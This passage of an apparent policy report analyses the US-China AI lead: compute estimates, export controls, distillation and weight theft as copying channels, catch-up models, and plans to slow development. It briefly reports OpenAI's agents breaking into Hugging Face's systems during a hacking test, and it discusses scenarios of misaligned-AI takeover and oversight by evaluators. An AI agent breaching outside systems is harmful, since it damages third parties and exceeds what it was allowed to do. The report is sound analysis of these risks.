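The difference between the United States and China is much larger. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies owned more than 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, or roughly a million H100-equivalents on the same figures (own arithmetic). The estimate leaves out chips smuggled into China and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports a count of about 2.7 million in spring 2026 that includes both, and a rougher estimate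 of 2.8 million based on the work that Chinese developers do. Even the higher figure for all of China is less than OpenAI and Google DeepMind together used a few months earlier.

Chinese developers have to share that compute, so individual companies are further behind. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. According to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American labs have 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese labs. Gan's baseline follower, whose own research matches that of a developer with one fifty-eighth of the leader's compute, is within that range.

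### Export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced Nvidia chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies responded partly by renting such chips in other countries, mainly in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a rule of November 2026 that closes much of this route. Under the rule, a data centre outside the United States needs a licence for the chips it uses if it gives a Chinese company access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* adds that some existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission and that officials will decide case by case, so the rule's effect depends on how strict they are.

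Estimates of how much compute is at stake vary. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's supply but a third of what is usable for the most advanced models, because they come in larger clusters. Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, puts the share at roughly 30%, as The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that rented chips made up 24% and smuggled chips a further 22%, as the Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*. The institute expected that, on the trend before the rule, China's compute would grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 8.8 million a year later, and the rented part from 1 million to 2.8 million.

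If the rule removed all the rented chips, China would have 6 million at the end of 2027 instead of 8.8 million. On the old trend it would have reached 6 million about seven months earlier, close to the six months in ChinaTalk's headline. But a seven-month delay in compute need not delay capability by as much. With 6/8.8 of the compute, research that would have taken 12 months takes about 14.5 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 17.6 at an elasticity of 1 (own arithmetic). The first year's loss would be smaller still, because rented chips start as a smaller share of the total.

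Companies expect larger effects. Lin cites a person familiar with the Chinese developer Moonshot as saying that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. Development time would double if Moonshot lost three-quarters of its research compute at an elasticity of 0.5, or half at an elasticity of 1 (own arithmetic). The consultant Paul Triolo told Lin that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on overseas data centres, so either loss is possible. A company hit by the rule also has reason to describe it as harmful.

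The controls may also speed up the growth of China's chip industry. The Straits Times quotes analysts who expect the new rule to make home-grown chips a priority rather than a back-up plan. This would reduce the American advantage in later years, though the same report says Chinese chips still lag behind.

### Anthropic's case that compute secures the lead

Anthropic's essay *2028* (May 2026) makes the fullest public argument that the United States can turn its advantage in chips into a long lead. It argues that more compute allows more experiments, which produce more algorithmic advances, and that AI systems doing research will speed up this loop until an advantage in compute becomes a durable lead in AI. In this account, better algorithms multiply the value of compute but cannot replace it. Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It thinks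 the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped chip smuggling, overseas chip rental and the unauthorised training of Chinese models on American models' outputs.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It competes with Chinese developers, who charge less for similar products, and the policies it recommends would restrict their access to chips and to Anthropic's models. The essay also assumes that more experiments produce a lasting algorithmic lead, which is the weakest step in its argument. Whether they do depends on the elasticity, how often large experiments are necessary and how quickly rivals learn the results.

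The formula for unequal compute gives a rough check on Anthropic's forecast of 12 to 24 months. Suppose China starts six months behind and American developers work at full speed for two years. At an elasticity of 0.5, China's lag at the end would be 12 months if American developers had 1.6 times its research compute, and 24 months if they had 3.1 times. Anthropic cites a study that puts the American advantage at about 11 times if the government tightens its controls, which would produce a lag of about five years (own arithmetic). By that standard Anthropic's forecast is cautious. But Chinese developers already work with a tenth or less of the compute of their American rivals and are only months behind. Either the formula leaves out something important or the elasticity is much lower than 0.5.

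Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese developers copy American models and use American chips that they should not have. A calculation by the Institute for Progress gives this some support. It found that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would imply a lead of about 13 months, and that training on American models' outputs closes about half of that lead, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a survey on a trading-news site.

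Others give more credit to the Chinese developers' own work. In *Two Loops*, published by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission two months before Anthropic's essay, Luong (2026) argues that these developers stay close largely because of openness. Most of them publish their models, other people build on them, and the improvements feed further development. By this account, Chinese developers would stay fairly close even if the United States closed every loophole. Anthropic observes that they now seem to be keeping their best models private, which would weaken this mechanism. Efficient methods also help. Josephson notes that the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, while a comparable Meta model took about 31 million on more powerful chips. He adds that DeepSeek's most valuable techniques work best at large scale, and concludes that export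 controls will slow such breakthroughs but not stop progress.

A lag of several months is consistent with both explanations. If the elasticity is near 0.5 and copying keeps the lag short, stopping the copying could lengthen the lag by years. If the elasticity is nearer 0.1, an 11-fold advantage in compute would lengthen the lag by only about six months over two years, even with no copying (own calculation).

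## How followers copy the leader, and how far behind they are

A follower doesn't have to discover everything itself, which may partly explain why Chinese developers with a tenth of their American rivals' compute are only months behind. Diffusion, the passage of the leader's progress to the follower, can happen through publications, staff who change employers, training on a rival's outputs, imitation of results already shown to be possible, and theft. Automated research would speed up some of these channels much more than others, and a secretive leader could close only some of them.

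### The channels

A developer can publish a method in a paper, or publish a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) so that anyone can download and run the model. Automated research would probably let followers copy published methods much faster, because AI systems could read a new paper and test its method the same day. A leader can stop publishing overnight, but its rivals would still benefit from everyone else's publications. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) observed that many of the best models still had public weights and that talented people still moved between leading companies and countries. They took both as signs that no all-out race was under way.

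People who change employers take knowledge with them, but only what the old employer knew on the day they left. Suppose an engineer leaves A for B, which is three months behind, and A's contract bars the engineer from working for a rival for six months. By the time the engineer can start at B, B has passed the point A had reached when the engineer left, however fast the two companies are moving. Waiting periods like this do not get shorter when research speeds up, so automation would probably reduce how much followers learn by hiring the leader's staff. Each employee would also know a smaller share of what the company's AI systems had found. The leader could reduce this learning further by restricting who sees what, though it can't erase what people remember.

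In distillation, the follower sends a better model many questions, often through the paid API that business customers use, and trains its own model on the answers. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it was distilled from with about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Distillation lets B approach the capabilities of A's best available model more cheaply, but not surpass them. AI systems could take over much of the work, such as choosing questions and filtering answers, which would speed up distillation. A can block customers it suspects, but its surest defence is to keep its best model off the market, which costs it revenue it could spend on chips.

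A developer also learns from a rival's success that an approach can work, even without seeing how the rival did it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, R1 was the first really capable reasoning model with public weights, although it did not fully catch up. Epoch AI finds DeepSeek's speed less puzzling if software improves several-fold a year, especially if the company relied heavily on distillation. Automated research would speed up imitation too, since B could try many routes to the same goal at once. To keep B from learning that an approach works, A would have to hide the result itself.

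Stealing a model's weights gives the thief everything the model can do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think companies cannot currently stop a determined state from stealing them. They cite an influential five-level security scale whose top level means withstanding the highest-priority operations of well-resourced states. They doubt that any quick fix could raise AI companies, which are probably at level 2 or 3, to level 4 or 5 within a few months. A thief still has to be able to run and improve the model, though AI systems could supply some of that skill.

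Automated research makes stolen weights more valuable, because a thief can use them to do research. If B stole A's weights at month 3 of the running example, it would erase a gap of 30 points, or two and a half years of research, in the time it takes to copy a file. B would then progress as fast as its compute allowed. Nobody yet knows whether AI will help thieves or defenders more. A leader that stopped publishing and selling would close two of the channels that automation speeds up, but it would still need much better security to prevent theft.

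### Gan's equation for a follower

Gan combines all these channels in a single number in his working paper of November 2026. Let G be the capability gap between leader and follower, a the follower's speed from its own research, and d the share of the gap that copying closes each month. Then

follower's speed = a + d × G

If d is 10%, copying closes a tenth of the current gap, so the follower copies quickly when it is far behind and slowly when it is close. If the follower overtakes the leader, it has nothing left to copy.

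Suppose the leader halts when the gap is G₀, and a stays constant. The gap then shrinks at the follower's speed, a + dG, so closing a small piece of it, dG′, takes dG′ / (a + dG) months. (The prime separates the small piece from the product of d and G.) Adding up all the pieces from G₀ down to zero gives the catch-up time:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / d, where u = d × G₀ / a

Here u is the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to that from its own research at the moment the leader halts. If u is 4, the follower was getting four-fifths of its progress from copying.

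The calendar lead follows from the same quantities. A follower that was keeping pace with the leader was moving at a + dG₀, so it was G₀ / (a + dG₀) months behind. It would catch up in exactly that time if it could keep up that speed. But its copying slows down as the gap closes, until it has only its own research to rely on, so catching up takes longer. Dividing one time by the other gives

catch-up time / calendar lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

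The ratio is close to 1 when the follower copies very little and rises without limit as it copies more.

In the running example, suppose B gained one point a month before automation, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from copying. With a gap of three points, d is about 27% and u is 4. If A stops, B closes about two of the three points in the first three months, but by then its speed has fallen to 0.45 points a month. B needs another three months to close the last point, so its catch-up time is six months, twice the calendar lead (own arithmetic).

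Gan uses the formula in reverse to work out how much copying the AI Futures Project's figures for China imply. Those figures are a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12 months.

| Calendar lead | Catch-up time divided by lead | u | Copying's share of the follower's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 | 15.8 | 94% |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 3.9 | 80% |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% |

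His full model also lets the follower's own research speed up as its compute grows and its systems improve. For a six-month lead it gives nearly the same share, 81%, with copying closing 10.6% of the gap each month.

Both of Gan's inputs are judgements from a worked example, and he describes them as illustrative. He also notes that the model implies the copying share, which nobody has measured. Gan derived the 80% share by assuming that catching up takes a year, so it can't be evidence for that assumption. If the follower made up a six-month lead in ten months instead of 12, copying's share would fall to about 68% (own arithmetic).

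The share of progress that comes from copying matters because a follower that does more of its own research loses less speed near the end. Gan varied this share in the full model while keeping the lead at six months. The follower catches up in 9.1 months if copying provides 61% of its progress, 7.6 months if it provides 41%, and 6.0 months if it provides none. He also tested policies to slow the follower, modeling chip restrictions as a cut in its own research and better protection of algorithms as a cut in copying. Slowing its own research by a quarter lengthens the 12 months to 13.5. Halving the rate of copying lengthens them to only 14.9, because the follower was already making the last part of its progress mostly through its own research.

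### Whether copying fades as the gap closes

In the constant-speed version of Gan's model, a leader that stops stays ahead for longer than its calendar lead only because copying fades. Other assumptions give very different answers. In the first three rows of this table, the leader is six months ahead when it stops, and the follower has been getting 80% of its progress from copying (own arithmetic).

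| What happens after the leader stops | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| Copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap (Gan's assumption) | 12 months |
| Copying continues at full speed until the follower draws level | 6 months |
| The follower can copy only the leader's released model, which is two months behind its best | 18 months |
| The follower steals the leader's weights | almost none |

If copying lags only because papers, products and people take time to reach the follower, it would continue at full speed after the leader stopped, because six months of the leader's work would still be on its way. The follower would also have more time to study a model that no longer changes.

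Some of the evidence favours Gan. Distillation can't take a follower past the model it learns from, and the hardest abilities may be the last to transfer, as R1's incomplete catch-up suggests. But nobody has tested the assumption directly, because no leading developer has ever stopped while its rivals carried on. The nearest case may be GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which closed models clearly surpassed only in 2024. Meta's open model, Llama 3 405B, took more than a year to match it. That is a long time to catch up when the best models were hardly improving, but without an estimate of how far behind Meta was at the start, it doesn't show which of the first three rows of the table is right.

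Gan's rule also limits how far ahead a leader can get in time. Gan shows that if the leader moves at a steady speed v, the gap settles at (v − a) / d. The calendar lead then settles at (1 − a/v) / d, which is less than 1/d. For the follower in the first row, 1/d is seven and a half months. If the leader's research speeds up tenfold while the follower's own research and the rate of copying stay the same, the gap grows towards about six years of progress at the old pace, but the calendar lead rises only from six months to a little over seven. If copying also speeds up tenfold, the gap settles at about seven months of progress at the old pace and the calendar lead shrinks to about three weeks (own arithmetic).

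### Measured lags

Most measurements compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which users can access only through the developer. This is an imperfect substitute for comparing China with the United States, because OpenAI has released an open-weight model and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed.

Analysts usually measure calendar lead by finding the earliest closed model that scored at least as high as a follower's model on some test, then counting the months between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to a general index of model ability. GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier. When GLM-5.2 was released, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, stood at 60, so the capability gap was nine points.

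Epoch AI's Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson reported in May 2026 on the lag in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which an earlier Epoch AI analysis also used. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models. The tests used specific hacking tasks and simulated networks, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives a broader estimate based on outside data. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a narrow test of visual reasoning, in which models answer questions about photographs of furniture assembly.

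| What the comparison covers | Period | How far open models trail closed ones |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch Capabilities Index | earlier estimate | 3 months (7 points) |
| General ability, Epoch Capabilities Index | from January 2026 | 4 months (8 points) |
| General ability, outside data | late 2025 | 4 to 8 months |
| Cyber tasks | most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber tasks | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
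| Furniture assembly | 2026 | about 7 months |

The figures all put the lag at several months, but it grew on the general index and shrank on cyber tasks, so the overall trend is unclear.

Even the general figure is less exact than it looks. Epoch AI compares the eight-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart, about twice the average lag. Scores rise in jumps, so the same gap in points can represent different numbers of months. Individual models are also hard to place. Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level that Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. The bottom of that range is below GPT-5, which was then eight months old, and the top is about level with GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out the same week (own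 comparison). If errors affect all the models in a similar way, the real uncertainty is smaller.

The measured lag also depends on the test. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint evaluation of Moonshot's later model Kimi K3 by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test that measures how far a model gets towards a working attack, using 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web-page code. The leading American models averaged about 76%. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the American models and couldn't complete the hardest stages. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain this. If so, copying transfers common skills sooner than rare ones, and a follower can be a few months behind on average but much further behind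 in the abilities that matter most.

Public tests may make open models in general look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers cannot have trained on. The public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured lag of four months might really be nearly eight. Private tests may overstate the gap, because people who run them often rent open models from outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and some hosts may run the models badly.

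Leads among the top American developers are much shorter. In Epoch AI's list of index scores, first place changed hands four times in the seven months after OpenAI took it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Google DeepMind led from 18 November to 11 December and from 19 February to 5 March 2026 (23 and 14 days, own count), and OpenAI regained first place each time. In three of the four changes the new leader was ahead by about a point or less, while the intervals around these scores span about ten points, so the true order may have been different. Some changes may also only reflect which company had released a model most recently.

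### How fast catching up gets cheaper

A follower with little compute can reach the leader's level later because the compute needed to train a model to that level falls every month. In December 2025 Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, estimated the rate of this fall by choosing a level of capability, finding successive models that reach it, and measuring how quickly their training compute falls. Epoch AI lists his median estimate as a 16-fold fall each year, and his overall best guess as 20-fold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

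This rate determines how long a follower must wait before it can do a training run that matches one the leader completes today. The table assumes the follower's compute does not grow (own arithmetic).

| Follower's training compute | At 2-fold a year | At 20-fold a year | At 200-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the leader's | 2 years | 5.6 months | 3.1 months |
| A tenth | 3.3 years | 9.2 months | 5.2 months |
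| A hundredth | 6.6 years | 18 months | 10 months |

If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and its compute also quadruples every year, as in Gan's model, it needs only about six months, at Scher's best guess, to match the leader's current capability. That is close to the measured lags. The calculation assumes that the follower learns more compute-efficient methods through diffusion as soon as they exist.

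Scher's estimate is very uncertain, partly because few developers disclose their training compute. Comparing a single pair of models can be misleading, as an example from Epoch AI shows. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall about 240-million-fold in a year.

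The estimate may also include gains from copying. When a developer trains a small model on a large one's answers, a practice called distillation, analysts usually count only the small model's training compute, although the result depends on both. Epoch AI notes that some studies have tried to exclude such models and still found very fast progress, so distillation is probably not the whole explanation. To the extent that it contributes, a high rate of catch-up efficiency reflects how little compute followers need to copy the leader, rather than how fast the leader's own software is improving. In that case, a leader that hid its models would slow its followers by more than the table suggests.

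### Released models and internal models

Nearly all the measured lags compare release dates, but developers finish models before they release them and use them for research in the meantime. If leader and follower both wait equally long, the lag between their releases equals the calendar lead between their laboratories. If they don't, the two differ:

lag between releases = calendar lead + follower's release delay − leader's release delay

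Suppose the measured lag between public releases is four months, and the leader holds its models back for three months before release while the follower holds its models back for one. The calendar lead between their best internal models is then six months (4 + 3 − 1, own arithmetic).

Delays of this size are realistic. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o3 as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. Measuring a follower's lag from publication instead of release would add almost four months, and Epoch AI's average lag between open and closed models is four months. The released version may have differed from the one OpenAI first described, and OpenAI had begun using the model internally before publication.

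A sudden acceleration makes the problem worse. At month 3 of the running example, A's best internal system is at 130 and B's is at 100. If A releases its models three months late and B releases at once, A's newest public model is also at 100, and outsiders see a tie. If A releases six months late, its newest public model is at 97, and A appears to be three months behind. In both cases, A's calendar lead is three months and its research lead is two and a half years (own arithmetic).

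Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, analyse how such a delay can hide a lead. In their model, two firms each choose how fast to develop, from zero to full speed, and each firm's progress becomes public only after L months. Both start by keeping pace with safety research, which advances at a fraction g of full speed. If one firm secretly switches to full speed, its rival doesn't find out for L months, and by then the first firm is ahead by L × (1 − g) months of full-speed work. With a six-month delay and safety research advancing at half of full speed, the lead is three months of full-speed work. The rival never closes the gap, even if it then goes to full speed too, because the model leaves out copying.

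Fudenberg and Koh mainly study whether two firms can hold back without government intervention. For middling levels of risk, they find that mutual restraint can last only if the delay before a rival can respond is below a certain limit, since a longer delay allows a bigger head start. They suggest that firms could benefit from revealing internal progress before release, for example through outside evaluators such as METR working inside the companies.

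Their model probably understates the lead that can stay hidden once AI does the research, because in it a firm's top speed doesn't depend on how good its unreleased systems are. In the running example, A moves ten times as fast because of its unreleased systems, so in the same three months of secrecy it makes as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace.

Release dates can also make a follower look further behind than it is. This could apply to Chinese developers, if Anthropic is right that they now hold back their best models. If a Chinese developer held its models back for five months and its American rival did so for two, a measured lag of six months would mean a calendar lead of only three months (own arithmetic).

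## What happens to the lead when the leader slows down

A leader that slows development loses part of its lead, while one that only delays its releases can keep developing at full speed in private. A leader may slow development to find out why one of its systems did something dangerous, or to let testing and safety research catch up with what its models can do. How much of its lead it loses depends on how fast its rivals can advance without it.

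### A two-week halt

Suppose A halts for two weeks at month 3 of the running example, when it is at 130 and moving at ten times the old pace. It loses 20 weeks of progress at the old pace, so its research lead falls from 130 weeks to 110. But B has just reached 100 and automated its own research, so it now covers each stretch as fast as A did. B needed 13 weeks to reach A's position before the halt, and it needs 11 afterwards (own arithmetic).

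The multiplier determines only how much progress A gives up. A would give up four weeks of progress at the old pace if the multiplier were 2, and almost four years if it were 100. In every case, A would lose two weeks to an equal rival.

The calendar lead does not reflect the loss right away. After the halt, B is still passing levels that A passed exactly three months earlier. The calendar lead drops to 11 weeks only at month 6, when B reaches 130. Catch-up time shows the loss at once, so it is the better measure for a developer deciding whether to stop.

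OpenAI provided a real example of a slowdown in 2026. In July its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning it uses to prepare models for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

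No estimate of the progress or revenue OpenAI lost seems to be public, but the length of the pause gives a rough idea. If OpenAI had been moving at twice its old pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic, stopping all progress for two weeks would have lost it four weeks of progress at the old pace, and two weeks relative to an equally fast rival (own arithmetic). The real loss was probably smaller, since the pause covered only one kind of training. The hold on the largest run could have set OpenAI back more, depending on when it had planned to start that run.

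First place among the top American developers can change hands quickly. One of Google DeepMind's recent spells at the top of Epoch AI's index lasted no more than two weeks. A company that halts alone can therefore lose its lead to another American developer long before any Chinese developer catches up.

### What a leader would do with the time

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that developers must slow how fast they improve their models. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, as companies used AI systems to help build their successors. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He warned that within six to 12 months more capable agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s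 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Amodei thinks researchers still have much to learn from existing models. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used it to advance alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). He wants outside evaluators working permanently inside each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally an agreement with authoritarian governments. He does not propose halting training. Meanwhile, he would protect the lead over China through chip controls and measures against theft and distillation.

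A company could also use its lead without waiting for anyone's agreement. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a condensed version of a technical supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, describes how a responsible company could do this, assuming it is between one and 12 months ahead. The company keeps improving its AI systems until they could automate both AI research and safety research, then stops making them more capable. It spends most of its lead checking that they are trustworthy and improving their safety work, then hands them the management of further research. It saves the rest because those systems will also need time to build their successors safely.

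The case for stopping late is that AI systems can then do the safety research. If A uses two months of its three-month lead at month 3, and its systems do safety research ten times as fast as people, it gets 20 months of work at the human pace. Stopping for two months before automation would use the same amount of lead but yield only two months of work (own arithmetic). The gain would be smaller if people had to check the results. The roadmap's designers expect human understanding to become the limit, which is one reason they would stop before building still more capable systems.

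They have modest hopes for this plan. With so little time, they consider a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome. They also discuss having the leader let rivals overtake it, put all its resources into safety, and give the results to whoever is in front. They doubt that company heads would accept this, or that the new leader would apply the results well.

### Slowing every American developer at once

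A government can slow all its companies together, which leaves their order unchanged and makes the lead over foreign rivals the relevant limit. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project proposes four ways to do it:

- A temporary pause, in which companies may use their chips only to serve outside customers.
- Minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish. This leaves 5% for making models more capable.
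- A rule that companies may use AI in their research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- A ceiling on risk, which independent assessors inside the companies would estimate.

The group would start with a pause if necessary, then move to the second or third rule and work towards the fourth. It would begin in earnest at about the Automated Coder, the point when AI can replace a developer's programmers.

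The group's case for acting alone rests on its estimate that China would need about a year to catch up with American developers if they halted. That estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation. The group also argues that China might choose to follow, and that experience with domestic rules would help if an agreement became possible later.

Poor security strengthens the argument for slowing down, because racing ahead could give China the most capable systems almost as soon as American companies have them. The group thinks that slowing capability research while quickly improving security might produce a larger lead later, when AI is more dangerous.

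As an illustration, the group supposes that full-speed development from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A risk ceiling might cut that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead. On these numbers, the United States would use up most of its lead to lower the risk by 35 percentage points, and the remaining risk would still be very large.

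The effect of the nine-month rule depends heavily on which rival A faces. Suppose A has to obey the rule and B does not. A's systems become good enough to take over its research at month 0, but A cannot use them for that until month 9. B automates its research at month 3 and overtakes A about ten days later. By month 9, B is at 160 and A is at 109 (own arithmetic). A can obey the rule and keep its lead only if the unregulated rival is much further from automation than B is, or depends so heavily on A's discoveries that it slows down too.

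### A leader that slows but does not stop

In Gan's model of a follower that both copies and does its own research, the follower can overtake only if the leader slows to below the speed of the follower's own research, a. If the leader slows to a steady speed v, the gap moves towards (v − a) / d, where d is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. This level is negative when v is less than a, so the follower eventually passes the leader unless the leader finishes first.

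Before automation, B gained one point a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from copying A, and stayed three points behind A. The table shows where B ends up if A slows down permanently (own calculations).

| A's speed, in points a month | Gap settles at | Calendar lead | Catch-up time if A then stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 points | 3 months | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 1.1 points | 2.3 months | 3.4 months |
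| 0.3 | 0.4 points | 1.3 months | 1.5 months |
| 0.1 | B overtakes after about 8 months | – | – |

At half speed, A is safe from being overtaken, but it has lost almost half the time it could later spend fully stopped. A government that slowed its companies early and planned a full halt for a crisis would have less time for that halt than its original lead would have allowed.

When the leader, A, slows down, the follower, B, also slows down because it has less to copy. By this report's own arithmetic, if A spends a year at half speed, A makes six fewer points of progress and B makes 4.2 fewer, so A's lead shrinks by only 1.8 points. If B did all its own research, A's slowdown would not affect B's progress, and A's lead would shrink by the full six points.

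In Gan's full model, where research speeds up as AI improves and compute grows, the leader normally gives half its compute to capability research. It can cut this share to about 0.9% without ever falling behind, because the baseline follower's own research is very weak. At 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. To avoid being overtaken once the two draw level, the leader must devote at least as much compute to capability research as the follower does, assuming both use it equally well. If the follower is its equal, the leader therefore cannot slow down permanently without falling behind.

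### Whether the United States can afford to slow alone

Donald Trump has opposed slowing down, arguing that the United States must not lose its lead over China. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins". Amodei shares some of this worry and accepts that the size of the American lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down on their own. They disagree mostly about how much slowing the lead allows.

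ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the US has more room to slow down than people think. It compares China to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream, about six or seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if China could not copy American work. American limits on compute would use up a good part of the lead but not all of it. If American companies only held back finished models for six more months, Chinese developers would be learning from material six months older, and the true gap might stay the same or widen. Such a delay gives more time for testing but does not slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies.

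In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts more weight on chips. He estimates that the United States has nine times China's AI compute, and expects this advantage to matter more as AI takes over research. He considers three ways the argument could fail: China could pool its chips while American companies cannot, export controls could break down, or the United States could lose its lead by accident.

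As a rough test of Gan's condition, suppose both countries normally give half their compute to capability research, and American companies cut their share to the 5% that the AI Futures Project suggests. With nine times the chips, they would have about 90% as much compute in capability research as China, because matching China would take a 5.6% share. The AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research would also advance capabilities, by as much as another 5% of compute would. This would raise the American effort to 1.8 times China's, though Chinese developers could read the published work too (own arithmetic).

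If five American companies shared the country's chips equally and China pooled all of its chips, each American company would have only 1.8 times China's compute. By this report's arithmetic, each would have to keep about 28% of its compute in capability research to match the Chinese project. An American slowdown that kept only 5% there would therefore depend on China not pooling its chips, or on the government being ready to let companies speed up again.

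Researchers also disagree about when the leader should slow down. The AI Futures Project wants most of the delay to come late, when the risk is highest and AI systems can help most with safety. It therefore prefers a risk ceiling to fixed shares of compute, which cause most of their delay early on. Gan finds that slowing down early is safer if the follower keeps racing. In his model, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 41% if the leader gives 5% of its compute to capability research and 25% to safety, but rises to 97% under a risk ceiling and 87% under the rule on older models. The risk ceiling and the rule on older models both slow the leader late, which lets the follower catch up at a high level of capability with weaker safety practices.

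These percentages are based on the AI Futures Project's illustrative 75% and on the assumption that the danger ends for everyone when the first country completes the transition. Gan's ranking is more informative than his numbers, and it suggests that the best time to slow depends on how well the follower could continue by itself near the end. Even the AI Futures Project grants that time at lower levels of capability may be worth more if rivals can easily steal or distil the leader's models.

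Others object that slowing alone gains too little time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far more than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed set on racing, and then as slowly as possible without losing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and he believes that companies can build it safely. A year fits within the AI Futures Project's estimate of the catch-up time, but the second year that Amodei hopes for does not, unless the lead grows or China also slows down.

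### Why a lead frozen by agreement still shrinks

The alternative is for both sides to slow down together. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends this in a scenario where the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. The scenario compares five options, which the site Timewell summarises. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, had already used the letters A to D for a similar scale and estimated how much time each plan would give.

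| Plan in *AI 2040* | What happens | Time for safety work in Greenblatt's version |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China slow down together and verify it | 10 years |
| B | The United States sabotages China's AI development | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leader burns some of its lead on safety | 2 to 9 months |
| D | The leader races at full speed | very little |
| S | Development halts indefinitely | not included |

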